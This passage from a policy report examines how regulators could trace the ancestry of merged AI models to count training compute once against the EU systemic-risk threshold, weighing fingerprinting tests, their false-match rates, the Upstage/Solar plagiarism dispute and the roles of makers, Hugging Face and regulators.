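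The program can only work out proportions for parents that someone suggests. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out one model's true parent and supplied its grandparents, the program gave one grandparent a 44% share, which reflected the model's distant ancestry rather than a merge recipe. The program does not cover stacked models or distillation, in which the student model contains none of its teacher's weights. Someone who deliberately disguises a model can defeat most of the evidence. The test was also small. It produced no errors in 107 comparisons, but even if those comparisons were independent, the true false-match rate could be as high as about 2.8%.

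### Two other approaches

A regulator can also test a model's ancestry without the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. If this happens much more often than it does with unrelated models, one probably descends from the other. On benchmarks with over 600 models, 90 to 95% of the pairs the test identified were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the true pairs.

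A high similarity score or matching answers can't show which of two models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) determines the order using a third model from the same family. Two fine-tunes lie in unrelated directions from their base model, but the base and one fine-tune lie in similar directions from the other fine-tune, because reaching either means undoing that other fine-tune's changes. With a single third model, this test identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions on language models. One version found the base model in all 16 families. It also usually identifies a merge as a descendant of the base its parents share, but it doesn't identify those parents.

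That is less of a drawback for count-once than it sounds, because the base model is usually enough to identify the one large training run behind a hobby merge.

### When an ancestor is missing

Suppose someone merges two fine-tunes of the same 70-billion-parameter model, and one parent's page doesn't name its base. Count-once should give 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But if the regulator treats that parent as a separate training run of the same size, the total is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the same as the plain sum and above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

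Ignoring unexplained parents would fix this case but create a loophole. A merge of descendants of Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B should count as 1.42 × 10^25 FLOP. If the maker left out the Qwen parent's history, the count would fall to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Testing would fill many of these gaps, but not all. Li and colleagues ran Nikolić and colleagues' test on their own collection, and it identified 146 of 160 true descendants (91%). If a regulator had to test both parents of a merge and the errors were independent, it would identify the base model of both only 83% of the time. At that rate, about 420 of the 2,519 recorded merges of Llama-3.1-70B would wrongly stay above 10^25, even if each had only two parents.

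Knowing a merge's ancestor doesn't always provide a compute figure. Mistral hasn't published a token count for Mistral-7B, so anyone estimating the compute behind a merge of its fine-tunes would have to guess, even if they knew every ancestor.

### False accusations

In the same trial by Li and colleagues, the test wrongly matched only one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Of its 147 matches, 146 (over 99%) were right. But true descendants made up a sizeable part of that collection, and they would be much rarer if a regulator searched Hugging Face for undeclared descendants of one base model. The table is based on the regulator checking a million models, with the same error rates as in the trial.

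| Undeclared descendants among a million models | Correctly found | Wrongly accused | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18,250 | 408 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 1,825 | 416 | 19% |
| 200 | 183 | 417 | 70% |

Checking a million unrelated models against all 37 base models in modelDNA's collection, instead of just one, would produce about 15,000 wrong matches at the same error rate. modelDNA's small test can't rule out an error rate of 2.8%, which would produce about 28,000 wrong matches in a search for a single base model's descendants.

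The regulator would get far fewer wrong matches if it tested only merges whose status depends on the result. By the middle estimate, a plain sum would put about 7,000 merges above 10^25 FLOP. Checking each one against the base model its maker names would produce about three wrong matches, which would favour the maker by confirming a shared ancestor that didn't exist.

A misleading similarity score led to a false accusation in January 2026. The head of a South Korean company claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from its competitor Upstage, derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, citing a 96.8% similarity between some of the models' scaling numbers. Upstage presented its training records at a public session the next day, and the accuser apologised the day after that, as Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports.

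Sionic AI, the accuser's company, later explained the mistake in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Scaling numbers are nearly all positive and close together, so the lists from any two models have a high cosine similarity. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.99 even though one rises and the other falls. After subtracting each list's average, the company found a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar and GLM, compared with about 1 between GLM and a real fine-tune of it.

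In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that existing measures gave high scores to pairs with a shared base, but two of them often failed to distinguish unrelated models from different sizes of one series. This matters for count-once because two sizes of a series usually come from separate training runs, so both should count.

### Who should do the checking

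The maker of a merge knows its immediate parents and can record them without extra work, since mergekit writes the recipe automatically. A rule could reasonably require makers to publish that recipe unedited, along with the recipes of any earlier merges they kept on their own disks. Requiring them to investigate the ancestry of the parent models would be unreasonable.

A merge is also unusually easy to verify. Anyone who has the parents and the recipe can repeat the merge in minutes and compare the two files, and a match is stronger evidence than a fingerprint. This doesn't work if a parent has disappeared from the site, and for a method like DARE, the maker must also have recorded the random seed.

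Hugging Face is in the best position to find missing records because it has the files. *Librarian Bot*, a suggestion posted by a bot on the site, explains that the bot already looks for mergekit's recipe files and suggests a merge label to the owner. The site could go further and refuse to publish a merge until its base_model field matched its recipe. Hugging Face's *Base Model Metadata Sprint* has also recruited volunteers to fill in missing parents by hand. Its guidelines sensibly tell them that no entry is better than a wrong one. However, they also tell volunteers to prefer the most direct ancestor, whereas count-once needs the original base.

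Fingerprinting uploads would take a manageable amount of compute. At two minutes each, one computer could process 21,000 merges in about a month, and a hundred computers could process all 2.96 million repositories in about six weeks. The site could then show uploaders a likely parent and ask them to confirm it, so a false match would annoy them without accusing them of anything. But the site can't check models hosted elsewhere, and it has no authority to decide anyone's legal duties.

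A regulator, unlike the merge's maker or an accuser, can demand the training records behind each base model's agreed compute figure. It should also decide disputes, and show the maker the evidence before imposing any duties. Upstage could answer its accuser in a day because it had complete training records and staff to present them, while a hobbyist might have only a recipe file.

Ancestry tests are least useful against a developer who trains ten models in secret and merges them. The parents would not be in any public collection, so modelDNA would have nothing to compare the merge with. To find that developer, a regulator would need records of large training runs from cloud companies or the developer.
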